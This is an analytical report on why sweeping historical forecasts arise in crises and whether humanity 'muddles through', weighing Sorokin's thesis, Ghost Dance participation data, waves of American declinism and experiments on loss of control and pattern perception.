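# Why sweeping forecasts appear in times of upheaval, and whether humanity usually muddles through

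## The two claims and what they mean

Writers have often responded to wars, epidemics, economic collapses and revolutions by announcing that one age of history is ending and another beginning. A common reply is that people say this in every crisis, and that humanity usually muddles through. Historians, sociologists, philosophers and professional forecasters have each studied parts of this disagreement, mostly without reading one another's work. In this report, an upheaval is a period of war, epidemic, economic collapse, revolution or rapid technical change that breaks settled routines. Many upheavals pass without a transition, which is a lasting change in how most people live, produce or are governed, such as industrialisation or the adoption of farming.

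Both sides of the exchange appeared within a few weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 1 April, nine days into Britain's first lockdown, the English philosopher John Gray (2020), in *Why this crisis is a turning point in history*, declared that the crisis was "not a temporary rupture in an otherwise stable equilibrium". He made claims that can be checked: globalisation had passed its peak, the airline industry would shrink as people travelled less, harder borders would last, and states would bring the production of medical supplies home. Sceptics answered that intellectuals have always used great crises to speculate about what comes after. They pointed to the influenza of 1918, which killed at least fifty million people but which most educated people had barely heard of a century later. A milder commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that the middle of a crisis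 is a poor time to survey history, and that the world after the pandemic would be just as connected as before, though perhaps less American.

### Where a forecast comes from and whether it is true

The exchange conflates two claims that need separate evidence. The first, about origins, is that upheaval produces grand narratives. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin put forward a scholarly version of this claim in 1950. The second, about outcomes, is that humanity usually muddles through.

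A grand narrative is an account that places the present within one large pattern of history and says where that pattern leads. Marxism, which holds that class struggle leads to a communist society, is the textbook case. The term goes back to the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who in 1979 defined the postmodern condition as "incredulity toward metanarratives". His sense was narrower than the one given here. Simon (2018) explains in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe* that a metanarrative in Lyotard's sense implies a philosophy of history and uses it to legitimise claims to knowledge. The broader sense suits forecasts better because it covers magazine essays as well as systems of thought.

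A millenarian movement is a group of people who expect a better order to replace the present one soon and completely. They may have no theory of history. Simon (2019), in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, makes a related point against the older view that modern philosophies of history are secular versions of Christian teaching about the last days. In the Christian version, change comes with the Last Judgement, and no course of human affairs leads up to it.

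Muddling through means coming out of a shock by many small adjustments, without collapse or transition. The phrase is an old British idiom that the political scientist Charles Lindblom made a technical term in 1959 for how officials make policy in small steps. Someone who applies it to the future is usually making a status quo forecast, in which things stay as they are or continue on their recent trend.

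Taken as a law, "humanity always muddles through" is also a theory of history. It places the present within one large pattern and implies that the pattern leads to nothing very dramatic. Simon reports a similar point by the philosopher Gianni Vattimo, that incredulity toward metanarratives is itself a metanarrative. The claim that humanity always muddles through may still be true, but it needs evidence like any other account of history.

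Suppose that upheaval really does breed grand narratives. It doesn't follow that any particular one is false. Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, wrote in open alarm in 1790, and he predicted that the French army would stay mutinous until "some popular general" won the soldiers' personal loyalty and became master of the king, the assembly and the whole republic. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power nine years later. (The king was dead by then, so the call isn't perfect, but it is remarkably good.)

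Forecasts made in calm times can also be wrong. On 17 February 1792 the British prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, told the House of Commons that the state of Europe had never given better reason to expect fifteen years of peace. He was cautious enough to admit that unforeseeable events might prove him wrong, and he based his revenue estimate on a four-year average instead of the excellent year just past. But he also proposed to cut taxes and trimmed spending on the army and navy, and within a year Britain and France were at war.

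So whether people are frightened or calm doesn't settle whether they are right. Philosophers call an attempt to discredit a belief through its origin a debunking argument. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then hears that the author wrote it as fiction and had no access to any such planet. The reader should drop the belief, because nothing that happened on the planet helped produce it. One common test of whether a belief's origin counts against it is whether the person would still have held the belief if the facts had been different.

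Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, discusses a case in which Joe tells Jane that she thinks certain policemen are innocent of murder only because she is afraid of black people. She would have the same fear, and so the same belief, if the policemen were guilty. Joe has given her a reason to stop relying on the belief, but he has not shown that the policemen are guilty, because her belief might be true by luck. Korman says explicitly that debunking arguments cannot by themselves establish that a belief is inaccurate.

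The test needs care when applied to beliefs about the future. Thurow reports an objection in which a drunk with poor aim throws a dart backwards over his shoulder and believes he will miss the bullseye. His belief is reasonable, yet he would hold it even if the dart were going to hit. Every belief inferred from past experience fails the test in this way, so every forecast fails it, including the sceptic's. It is fairer to ask how far a forecast depended on the available evidence, for example whether Gray would have announced a turning point in a crisis that was not one.

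That question has a standard form in probability:

odds of a transition after the announcement = odds before × (chance of the announcement if a transition is coming ÷ chance of the announcement if none is)

The odds before the announcement come from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If a commuter's train ran late on 4 of the last 40 mornings, the base rate is one in ten, a sensible starting guess for tomorrow. Suppose, for illustration, that one crisis in twenty brings a transition. If writers announce a new age in nine out of ten crises whether or not a transition follows, the two chances in the formula are equal, and the chance of a transition stays at one in twenty after an announcement. If they announce it in nine out of ten crises that bring a transition but only three out of ten that don't, an announcement raises the chance to about one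 in seven.

If the sceptic is right that "people always say so", readers therefore have reason to return to the base rate, but no reason to go below it.

Even that may be too generous. Korman describes a reply to debunkers that looks for a third factor, something that explains both the belief and the fact. Upheaval could be exactly that. If wars and epidemics breed grand narratives and also bring transitions more often than quiet decades do, then grand narratives will cluster around real turning points even if no writer has any special insight. (Someone who already knows that there is a pandemic on would still learn nothing extra from the essay.)

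Frightened people often have arguments for what they believe. Thurow writes that a psychological account of the origin of religious belief might debunk it if that were the whole story, but that most believers also rely on arguments of various sorts. Burke argued that the assembly had gained its power over the army by detaching the soldiers from their officers, and that soldiers who no longer obey their officers will obey only a man they admire. An opponent in 1790 had to say what was wrong with that reasoning, whatever Burke's state of mind.

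### Three readings of "muddles through"

The claim about outcomes is harder to test than it sounds, because people use the phrase for at least three different results:

1. Survival: the species comes through the shock.
2. Institutions: states, laws and organisations persist, and change in small steps.
3. Trends: long-run trends, such as economic growth, return after the shock.

Humanity survived the French Revolution, but political institutions did not, at least in France, where the monarchy fell in 1792 and an emperor had replaced the republic by 1804. A Parisian who said in 1789 that everyone would muddle through was right or wrong depending on what he meant. The danger is that a speaker asserts the claim about institutions and then defends it with evidence of survival, which is a much weaker claim because humanity has survived every event in recorded history.

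Gray's essay makes the same distinctions. He never doubted survival: "Life goes on, if differently than before", he wrote, and he regarded what people call an apocalypse as the normal course of history. He expected the British political system to "survive intact" but thought the disintegration of European institutions was a realistic prospect. He flatly denied that the old trends would return.

His forecasts about air travel and globalisation have done badly so far. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, passenger traffic rose 5.3% in 2025 to a record, and its director general described growth as back in line with historical patterns. DHL's *Globalization holds firm at a record level* (2026) summarises an index that two researchers at New York University compiled for the logistics company. The index runs from 0%, where nothing crosses a border, to 100%, where borders and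 distance make no difference. It stood at 25% in 2025, level with the record set in 2022, and international travel and migration were at all-time highs. Both organisations have a commercial interest in heavy cross-border traffic, but it would be hard to hide a decline in the airline industry.

A different series gives a different answer. DHL also reports that trade between the United States and China fell from a peak of 3.6% of world trade in 2015 to 2.0% in the first three quarters of 2025. In that series, the trend broke before the pandemic. Gray also expected governments to curb the global market, and the recent rise in American tariffs fits that expectation reasonably well.

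"Return" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a growth rate or a level. The IATA statement is about the rate. If something grows by 5% a year, loses three years of growth to a shock and then resumes growing at 5%, its growth rate has returned, but its level stays permanently about 14% below the old path. Whether that counts as muddling through is partly a matter of taste, and one should decide before looking at the data.

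Pitt gave an early statement of the trend reading in the same speech that promised peace. He argued, crediting Adam Smith, that capital accumulates at compound interest. Calamity can check this process but never end it, he said, and the first interval of prosperity begins to repair the damage. Britain's growth over the following century supported this argument, while his forecast of fifteen years of peace fared much worse.

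With compound interest, the growth rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 200 years, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In mathematics, such a point is called a singularity. In forecasts about AI, the word more loosely means a time when machine-driven progress becomes too fast to predict or follow.

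This makes the idea of a status quo forecast ambiguous. "Things will stay as they are" and "the trend will continue" mean nearly the same thing when the trend is flat or rising gently, but they are opposites on a hyperbolic curve, where extending the curve means predicting an upheaval. A forecast that extends the curve is also a grand narrative in the wide sense, since it predicts the future from one long pattern. By contrast, Simon argues that many visions of the technological future since 1945 don't form a story at all, because they involve a change that disconnects the future from everything before it.

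### Which past cases count

The sceptic's "usually" is a claim about a base rate, which depends on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. The commuter's train was late on one morning in ten, but suppose it is snowing today and the train was late on three of the five snowy mornings. Most people would use the snowy mornings to estimate the chance of a delay, because snow plainly affects trains, although five is a small sample. The choice is less clear with historical shocks. Someone judging Covid-19 in April 2020 could have counted the pandemics of the past century, every great epidemic on record, or every sudden shock to world trade, and each class might have given a different answer.

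A selection effect is a distortion that arises when only some cases survive, get published or are remembered. For example, people at a school reunion seem to be doing rather well, partly because those who are doing badly stayed at home. Burke's prediction about a popular general benefits from this effect. Readers still quote it because Napoleon took power, and few people look for frightened predictions from 1790 that came to nothing.

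The sceptic also benefits, especially on the question of survival. An extinct species can't look back at its history, so anyone who looks back at humanity's will find that it has always survived, whether the risks it faced were tiny or large.

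## Whether upheaval produces grand narratives or makes them famous

The Russian-American sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who founded Harvard's sociology department, formed his view of crises by living through them. Alalykin-Izvekov recounts in *The Anatomy of a Sociocultural Crisis* that as a young man Sorokin regarded wars and revolutions as little more than nuisances in humanity's progress toward perfection. The First World War, the revolution of 1917 and the Russian civil war ended that optimism. The Bolsheviks sentenced him to death, relented, and banished him in 1922.

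In the first chapter of *Social Philosophies of an Age of Crisis* (1950), Sorokin argued that most significant philosophies of history had appeared during serious crises, or just before or after them. His cases included the periods of disorder between Egypt's kingdoms. He also cited Augustine, who began *The City of God* soon after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, and the North African historian Ibn Khaldun, who lost his parents to the Black Death and spent his career among failing dynasties. Sorokin claimed that 70 to 80 per cent of the thinkers had been in prison, in exile or in other serious trouble.

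Sorokin, who tied sweeping forecasts to times of crisis, made one himself. He argued that whole cultures alternate between a "sensate" type that trusts the senses and pursues material goods, an "ideational" type that looks to spiritual truth, and a blend of the two, and that wars and revolutions cluster during the transitions. He thought that the sensate culture of the West was near its end and that a different type would replace it.

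### What Sorokin did not count

Every case on the list joins a crisis to a philosophy of history. To learn whether the two really go together, one also has to count the calm periods, and the crises in which nobody wrote anything memorable. Suppose a historian sorts forty decades into crisis and calm, and notes whether a major grand narrative appeared in each:

| Invented figures | Narrative appeared | None appeared | Share with a narrative |
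|---|---|---|---|
| 30 crisis decades | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| 10 calm decades | 8 | 2 | 80% |

A calm decade is just as likely to produce a grand narrative as a crisis decade. Three-quarters of the narratives (24 of 32) come from crisis decades only because there are more of those decades. The 24 cases alone can't show whether upheaval produces narratives, because that also depends on how many come from calm decades. If the calm decades had produced two narratives instead of eight, their rate would be 20% and Sorokin would have a strong case, even though the number from crisis decades would still be 24.

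It is also easy to count thirty decades out of forty as crisis decades when only fifteen contain a real crisis. Suppose those fifteen fall at random, and a narrative counts as a hit if it appears in a crisis decade or in the decade before or after one. A narrative then misses only if its own decade and both neighbouring decades are calm. The chance of that is about 0.625 × 0.625 × 0.625, or 24%, so roughly thirty decades count as hits. Writers who paid no attention to events would still score about 75%.

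Whether a real work counts as belonging to a time of upheaval depends heavily on how many years apart the two can be. Ibn Khaldun wrote his famous introduction to history in the 1370s, nearly thirty years after the plague. The Russian naturalist Nikolay Danilevsky, whose theory of separate civilisations Sorokin discussed at length, published *Russia and Europe* in 1869. That was thirteen years after the Crimean War, eight years after the end of serfdom and almost half a century before the revolution. One could link the book to any of these events or to none.

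The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, the best-known Egyptian lament over social upheaval, survives in a single papyrus from many centuries after the disorder between the Old and Middle Kingdoms. Many Egyptologists now think its author lived in the Middle Kingdom, when order had returned. If they are right, people in a fairly settled society wrote, or at least enjoyed, a story about chaos.

Then there are the narratives of good times. Sorokin's own first big book, on crime and punishment, came out in 1913 with 1914 on its cover. It ended by announcing where history leads: to a human being who is full of love for others and needs no law or imposed duty. That is as grand a narrative as anything he wrote later. He recalled his outlook in those years as optimistic and much like that of most Russian and Western thinkers in what he called "the pre-catastrophic decade". Belief in progress was the common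 property of educated people before 1914. The population equation of 1960, which reaches infinity in 2026, likewise dates from prosperous years. (By Sorokin's rule the book of 1913 would still score as a hit, because a world war began the next year.)

Sorokin's percentage for prison and exile also needs a comparison, because it doesn't show whether philosophers of history were punished more often than the poets and ministers around them. Ibn Khaldun, for example, was imprisoned in Fez on suspicion of plotting against the sultan he served, a risk courtiers ran whether or not they had a theory of history. Some philosophers of history were probably punished for their ideas, in which case the hardship can't have been the source of those ideas.

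Sorokin may well be right that crises lead people to produce more grand narratives, and it would be slightly surprising if they had no effect. But his list would look much the same if crises only made such narratives famous.

### Counts that keep the calm cases

Two American sociologists, Kiser and Drass, used a better design in *Changes in the core of the world-system* (1987), which studied the production of utopian novels in Britain and the United States between 1883 and 1975. The "core" in the title is the group of rich states that dominates the world economy. Their follow-up, *Structural Roots of Visions of the Future* (1988), covered only the United States and separated novels about a better society from novels about a worse one. They expected the numbers of both to change with periods of crisis and stability in the world's politics, economy and culture. They tested this with a time-series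 analysis, which follows a count from year to year alongside other conditions, and concluded that changing world conditions affect both kinds of novel.

This method has the great merit of counting quiet years too. Its conclusion is less specific than Sorokin's, though, since conditions could "affect" the number of novels by raising it in good times as well as in bad. The ninety-three years also contain only a handful of separate crises, so there is less evidence here than one might expect from so long a period.

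Novelists also copy each other. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), about a Bostonian who wakes up in a socialist America in the year 2000, sold hundreds of thousands of copies and provoked dozens of sequels and rebuttals. The wave of American utopian novels in the 1890s may owe as much to that book as to the decade's strikes and bank failures.

Religious movements provide more cases. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace proposed a general theory in 1956 and coined the term "revitalization movement" for deliberate, organised attempts to build a more satisfying culture, including millenarian movements. According to *Revitalization Movements*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, he held that all religions begin in such movements and linked them to individual or social stress. Stated this broadly, the theory is hard to test because someone is always under stress.

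The two Ghost Dances make a test possible because many peoples heard about them but only some joined. Around 1870 Wodziwob, a prophet among the Northern Paiute of western Nevada, predicted that the dead would return, and his followers danced to bring this about. The movement spread through Nevada, California and Oregon. A second Ghost Dance spread from the same part of Nevada in 1890, mostly east to the Great Plains.

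In 1975 the sociologist Michael Carroll published a quantitative study of which Plains tribes took up the Ghost Dance of 1890. *Hypothesis of demographic revitalization*, a chapter of Russell Thornton's 1986 book on the 1870 and 1890 Ghost Dances, reports that in 1976 another scholar, Brown, remarked that population loss probably explained why some tribes took part and others didn't, but did not pursue the idea. Thornton pursued it, reasoning that a ritual for bringing back the dead should appeal most to peoples who had recently lost many members and were in danger of disappearing. He found support for this in the records of 1890, then repeated the analysis on the 1870 dance.

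The repeat study, Thornton (1982), in *Demographic Antecedents of Tribal Participation in the 1870 Ghost Dance Movement*, covers 103 peoples who knew of the dance. Of these, 82 performed it at least once and 21 never did. The restriction to peoples who knew of it matters, because a tribe that had never heard of the dance could not turn it down, a point that Thornton makes again in *Ghost Dance participation and depopulation*, another chapter of the 1986 book. His counts give exactly the four boxes that Sorokin's list lacks:

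| Peoples who knew of the 1870 dance | Joined | Did not join | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost 50% or more since the 1850s | 33 | 8 | 80% |
| Lost less than 50% since the 1850s | 12 | 11 | 52% |
| Lost 80% or more since European contact | 30 | 11 | 73% |
| Lost less than 80% since European contact | 23 | 8 | 74% |
| 200 members or fewer | 50 | 4 | 93% |
| More than 200 members | 32 | 17 | 65% |

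Tribes were more likely to join if they were small or had recently lost population. Losses over the whole period since European contact made no difference overall. Among the larger tribes, those that had met Europeans before 1800 were much less likely to join than those with later contact (9 of 20 against 23 of 28). Thornton had found the same pattern for 1890, and suggested that surviving a long decline might give a large tribe confidence. Tribes seem to have responded to recent losses that threatened their existence, rather than to crisis in general, and the prophecy promised to undo those losses.

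However, the figures are weaker than they look. Most of the population estimates for the 1850s are guesses, which Thornton marks as such. His claim that recent losses mattered especially among small tribes depends on a comparison group of four tribes, two of which joined. He reports this result as statistically significant at the 5% level, but Fisher's exact test, which suits tables this small, gives about a 10% chance of a split at least that uneven if losses made no difference.

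In a harsh review of Thornton's book *We Shall Live Again*, Henry Dobyns (1986) complained that Thornton had counted different kinds of units together. The 1890 data, for example, list the village of Acoma alongside "Keres", a group of villages that includes Acoma. When Dobyns counted again village by village, the total rose from 73 to 91 and the clearest correlation became stronger.

That is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of the change comes from seventeen extra villages that had lost few people and did not take part, and neighbouring villages that shared a language and ceremonies may well have made what was effectively one decision. The same problem may affect Thornton's list for 1870 in the other direction. It has separate entries for seven groups on one Oregon reservation, Grand Ronde, and six of them danced.

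Contact between neighbours may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of distress. Kerbo, in *Movements of "Crisis" and Movements of "Affluence"*, describes how sociologists' dissatisfaction with theories of stress and deprivation helped "resource mobilization" theory gain acceptance. On that view, people nearly always have grievances, and movements grow where there are also organisers, money and contacts. A small group on a crowded reservation had both the grievance and the contacts, so it is hard to separate the two explanations with Thornton's data.

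His tables also measure how far a prophecy spread after someone had made it. The prophecy itself is a single case. Hittman (1973), in *The 1870 Ghost Dance at the Walker River Reservation*, argued that Wodziwob's movement arose from the loss of land and related hardships, rather than being one more episode in a regional tradition of prophetic dances. Two years of epidemics had just killed about a tenth of the people on Wodziwob's reservation, which fits Sorokin's account. But if there was a tradition of such prophecies, some prophets must have spoken in better years, when few people listened.

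### Writing, reception and memory

Most people would name *The Decline of the West*, by the German schoolteacher Oswald Spengler, as the obvious example of a book inspired by a lost war. It compares civilisations to organisms that grow, age and die, and places Western Europe in its old age. The first volume appeared in 1918, the year of Germany's defeat, and sold tens of thousands of copies over the next few years.

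Spengler wrote *The Decline of the West* before Germany's defeat, so the defeat can't have prompted it. By his own account, he conceived the book in 1911, settled on the title in 1912 and had a complete manuscript when war broke out in 1914. He then revised it until the spring of 1917. In the preface, dated December 1917, he hoped the book would not be unworthy to stand beside Germany's military achievements, which suggests he did not expect Germany to lose.

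Spengler's case still gives Sorokin some support. Spengler said that he began from the political events of 1911, when France and Germany nearly went to war over Morocco, and that he already thought a world war was close. So *The Decline of the West* can be called a product of the approaching crisis, if the period just before a crisis counts. Germany's defeat gave the book a mass readership. Francis Fukuyama's essay on the end of history similarly appeared some months before the Berlin Wall fell.

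Public reception alone could make grand narratives appear to cluster in times of crisis. Suppose writers produce a hundred of them every decade, and the public takes up one in a calm decade and ten in a decade with a crisis. If half of all decades contain a crisis, ten out of every eleven famous narratives (about 91%) will come from those decades, even though upheaval had no effect on the writing. A historian who starts from the famous books, as Sorokin did, would find the same pattern he found.

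Losing the war may have led Spengler's readers after 1918 to believe him, but the defeat is not a reason to discount him, because he did not write in response to it.

Whether a movement is remembered also depends on who wrote about it. The two Ghost Dances had the same aim and began in the same part of Nevada, but scholars wrote about the 1890 dance while it was going on. In *Prior scholarship on the Ghost Dance movements* (1986), Thornton could find no publication on the 1870 dance from before 1904, thirty-five years after the movement began. He attributes the difference to the larger area of the second dance, its probable closeness to larger white populations and their newspapers, and the rise of anthropology as a profession between the two dances.

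The massacre at Wounded Knee in December 1890, in which American soldiers killed more than two hundred Lakota, led people to remember the second Ghost Dance as a doomed last stand. The historian Louis Warren instead sees the dance as a forward-looking religion that encouraged peace with white Americans and long outlived the massacre, according to Reading Religion's review of his book *God's Red Son*. If he is right, the movement was less millenarian than people remember.

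If reception and memory largely determine which forecasts become famous, there should always be people who expect the end of the world, and polls suggest that there are. In 2012 the polling company Ipsos asked about 16,000 people in 21 countries whether the world would end in their lifetime, and about one in seven agreed. In 2010, 41% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that Jesus Christ would definitely or probably return by 2050. In April 2022 Pew asked a different question, whether humanity is living in the end times, and 39% of American adults said yes.

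None of these years was entirely calm. The first two followed a financial crisis, Mayan doomsday prophecies were also popular in 2012, and by April 2022 there was a pandemic and a war in Ukraine. The polls also asked different questions, so their answers can't establish a trend. The differences between countries are more informative. In the Ipsos poll, 22% of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime, compared with 6% of the French, though both countries had been through the same financial crisis. Religion and national habit seem to explain that gap better than upheaval does.

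### Waves of American decline

The United States has gone through the sequence of shock, narrative and failed forecast often enough for people to compare the episodes. In the winter of 1988 the political scientist Samuel Huntington pointed out in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans had been announcing their country's decline in waves since the late 1950s. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) revisits his list of waves, symbolized in turn by Sputnik, Vietnam, the energy crisis and Japan.

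There was real upheaval each time. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the American economy was sliding into its worst recession since the 1930s. In 1968, within weeks of the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, European hotels and exchange offices refused dollars. After the oil shocks and the long slump of the 1970s, the economist Charles Kindleberger declared that "the dollar is finished as international money", and *The Coming Currency Collapse* became a best-seller.

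The wave of forecasts in the late 1980s had the weakest basis. America's share of world output had been roughly constant since the 1960s, yet the historian Paul Kennedy had a surprise best-seller with *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, which argued that the United States was overstretching itself as earlier empires had.

By contrast, 1998 was calm. The Soviet Union was gone, Japan had stagnated, American business was investing heavily, and Phenomenal World finds no politics of crisis. People still made grand claims, but optimistic ones. That July, the economist Rudi Dornbusch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote, "This expansion will run forever". A recession came less than three years later. Together with Sorokin's cheerful book of 1913, this suggests that upheaval affects whether grand narratives are hopeful or gloomy more than whether people produce them. Two examples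 don't prove this, but a historian who counts only prophecies of doom will miss the possibility.

Upheaval doesn't completely determine whether forecasts are pessimistic or optimistic. One optimist recalled in an interview with American Heritage that Kennedy himself had divided the writers of his day into "declinists" and "revivalists", the optimist being among the latter. The same worries drew readers to both groups. The revivalist argued that the analogy between the United States and Britain failed, partly because by 1900 Britain had never outweighed other powers as the United States did.

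In some waves, the narrative helped create the crisis. After Sputnik, various experts claimed that the Soviet Union had thousands of intercontinental missiles, about a hundred times the Central Intelligence Agency's estimate, which was itself too high. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and later suspected that he and others had "distorted the facts and created a myth". Phenomenal World goes further and argues that American elites have repeatedly cultivated declinism to win support for military spending. The missile gap fits that description well, but the historian Paul Kennedy's work doesn't, because he blamed military burdens for the fall of empires.

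Huntington's own explanation of why forecasts of decline failed makes the record of those failures harder to use. He thought declinists "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting". Alarm after Sputnik brought money for research, education and arms, and the boom of the 1960s followed. A forecast of decline can therefore fail because people believed it and acted to prevent the decline. It would be a mistake to count such a forecast among those that were simply wrong.

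Huntington's account can excuse any failed forecast of decline, because it can credit the declinists with preventing the decline they predicted. Testing it requires looking at each wave of alarm for signs that the alarm changed anything. There are some signs for Sputnik but hardly any for Japan, because Japan's growth faltered for reasons of its own and would presumably have done so even if no American had worried about it.

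Huntington's theory can also be tested, because it implies that a period without alarm is dangerous. The calm of the late 1990s is the obvious test case. American manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000, then fell slightly between 2000 and 2025. This fits his theory, but it is only one case, and manufacturing is a narrow measure of national strength.

*Histories of Decline* is part of a new wave of declinism that has been running since 2016. The essay recounts the earlier false alarms, then argues that this time the alarm won't bring renewal, because the open politics and competitive economy that Huntington relied on are in doubt. The earlier waves aren't enough reason to dismiss that argument. If Huntington was even partly right, the United States came through some of them because enough people didn't take its recovery for granted.

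## Why people in upheaval look for a large explanation

Counting cases can show whether grand narratives cluster in bad times, but not why people turn to them. Scholars have suggested that people who lose control of their lives look harder for patterns, that communities that fall apart need a new way to live, and that political movements need stories that attract recruits. Upheaval may also be a good reason to expect large change, a possibility sceptics often overlook. These explanations could all be true, but they imply different things about who adopts a grand narrative and when.

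### Loss of control

People who can't influence events may try to make sense of them, because seeing a pattern lets them guess what comes next. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments that tested this idea. In one, volunteers tried to work out a hidden rule but received random feedback, so nothing they did helped. A comparison group did the task without feedback. Everyone then looked at 24 grainy pictures, half of which contained a faint object. Both groups found nearly all the real objects. In the 12 empty pictures, the volunteers who had received random feedback reported seeing about five objects, and the comparison group reported between three and four.

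The other experiments removed control in different ways and tested different kinds of pattern. The group sizes below follow from the published statistics, and p is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if loss of control made no difference.

| What the experiment measured | People | Lacked control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for structure, on a questionnaire | 29 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
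| Objects seen in 12 empty pictures | 36 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Belief that a superstitious act affected an outcome | 41 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Objects seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 25 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Bad reports remembered about a company that had four | 44 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Objects seen in 12 empty pictures, repeated | 50 | 5.4 | 3.2 and 3.5 | 0.03 |

In the experiment with random dots, everyone first recalled a threatening event, but only half recalled one they could not control, so fear alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The half who recalled a lack of control also judged conspiracies more likely in ambiguous stories. In the last row, one comparison group had recalled no event. The other had recalled a loss of control but then filled in a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them, which apparently cancelled the effect.

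Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small but pointed to the consistency of the results. The results are a little too consistent, since five of the six p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05. An experiment of this size has at most about a one-in-six chance of producing a p-value in that range, however strong the real effect is. Six experiments on a real effect would normally produce more scatter, with a clear failure or two and some much smaller p-values. P-values tend to bunch just below 0.05 when researchers report only the analyses that worked. The pattern doesn't prove that this happened here, but it is a reason to wait for replications.

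The replications have mostly failed. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (Van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments in which manipulating people's sense of control had no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, belief in the paranormal or the tendency to detect unseen agents. Van Elk and Lodder also redid an earlier meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies) and found strong signs that journals had published successes and left out failures. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reports six online studies with much larger samples. In the first, 272 people described an event they couldn't control, one they controlled completely, or last night's dinner. Those who recalled an uncontrollable event felt less in charge of their lives afterwards, but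 they scored slightly lower on conspiracy belief than those who described dinner (3.66 against 3.99 on a seven-point scale).

Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, then pooled published and unpublished studies and found an average effect close to zero. But *Reasons to believe*, a larger meta-analysis of 279 studies, found a correlation of 0.16 between conspiracy belief and what it calls existential motives, roughly the need to feel safe and in control. The link was weaker in experiments but did not disappear. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people in conspiracy belief.

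Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that remembering a bad day is a poor substitute for losing control. In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) examined what more than a thousand volunteers had written and found that memories of low and high control also differed in how emotional they were and in what part of life they concerned. Experimenters may therefore have been changing several things at once. Bukowski and colleagues also point out that most of the failed replications altered the original procedure. Two experiments from 2011, in *Lacking Control: Situation Valence, Effects of Perceived Control, and Illusory Pattern Perception*, also suggest that lack of control was not the only influence, since people who lacked control in a bad situation saw more illusory patterns, but people who lacked it in a pleasant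 one saw far fewer.

### Evidence from real threats

The Israeli psychologist Giora Keinan questioned 174 Israelis around the time of the Gulf War of 1991, some from areas that Iraqi missiles had hit and some from areas they had not. In 1994 he reported that magical thinking, such as the belief that it is safer to enter a sealed room right foot first, was more common in the areas under attack. The difference was greatest among people who dislike ambiguity. This is better evidence than the laboratory provides, because a missile attack takes away more control than a memory exercise does. But Keinan had no measurements from before the war, and the two groups may already have differed.

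Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt followed people over time in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (2022). Conspiracy belief rose among the losers of a political referendum. Tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather, and those beliefs changed along with how much control people felt they had. The researchers had failed to produce the effect online, but they found something like it in the field. The tornado victims' focus on the weather suggests that people in trouble look for an explanation of that particular trouble, and are not simply readier to see patterns anywhere.

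Studies of whole countries are harder to interpret. *Superstition and Economic Threat* (Padgett and Jorgenson, 1982) compared the number of articles on astrology, mysticism and cults in a German periodical index from 1918 to 1940 with real wages, unemployment and industrial production. Economic threat predicted two of the three counts. But as unemployment fell in the middle and late 1930s, the Nazi government was also suppressing astrologers and occult societies, so fewer articles on astrology would have appeared even if Germans had become no less superstitious.

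*Environmental Threat and Parapsychological Contributions to the Psychological Literature* (1984) found a similar pattern in the United States, where parapsychology's share of psychological publications rose with unemployment between 1929 and 1975. Unemployment was highest in the 1930s, and in 1934 J. B. Rhine of Duke University published the book that made extrasensory perception fashionable. The timing of Rhine's influence could have produced much of the correlation in a series of this length.

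None of these studies measured belief in a theory of history, so even a solid link between lost control and superstition would not show that losing control draws people to such theories. Seeing a face in television static is very different from concluding that Western civilisation has entered its old age. According to the theory, people also want order, but they could find it equally well in a new age, a strong government, a god who is in charge, or the thought that things always work out in the end. Loss of control might therefore explain the belief that "we will muddle through" about as well as it explains belief in sweeping change.

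### Broken communities

Upheaval affects many people at once, and anthropologists have generally looked for causes in what happens to groups. Many have used the idea of relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they have. The term comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War. Military policemen, who were rarely promoted, were more satisfied with their prospects than men in the air corps, who were promoted often. The airmen saw colleagues promoted and expected the same for themselves.

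In 1962 the anthropologist David Aberle applied the idea of relative deprivation to millenarian movements. He argued that such movements can appear among people who are not especially poor, if they have lost wealth, status or self-respect that they had good reason to expect. They can appear even when conditions are improving, if expectations rise faster. The theory can therefore be made to fit almost any case after the fact, since someone always has less than they hoped for. Aberle recognised that one can't predict from deprivation alone whether people will form a movement, or whether they will try to change the world or withdraw from it.

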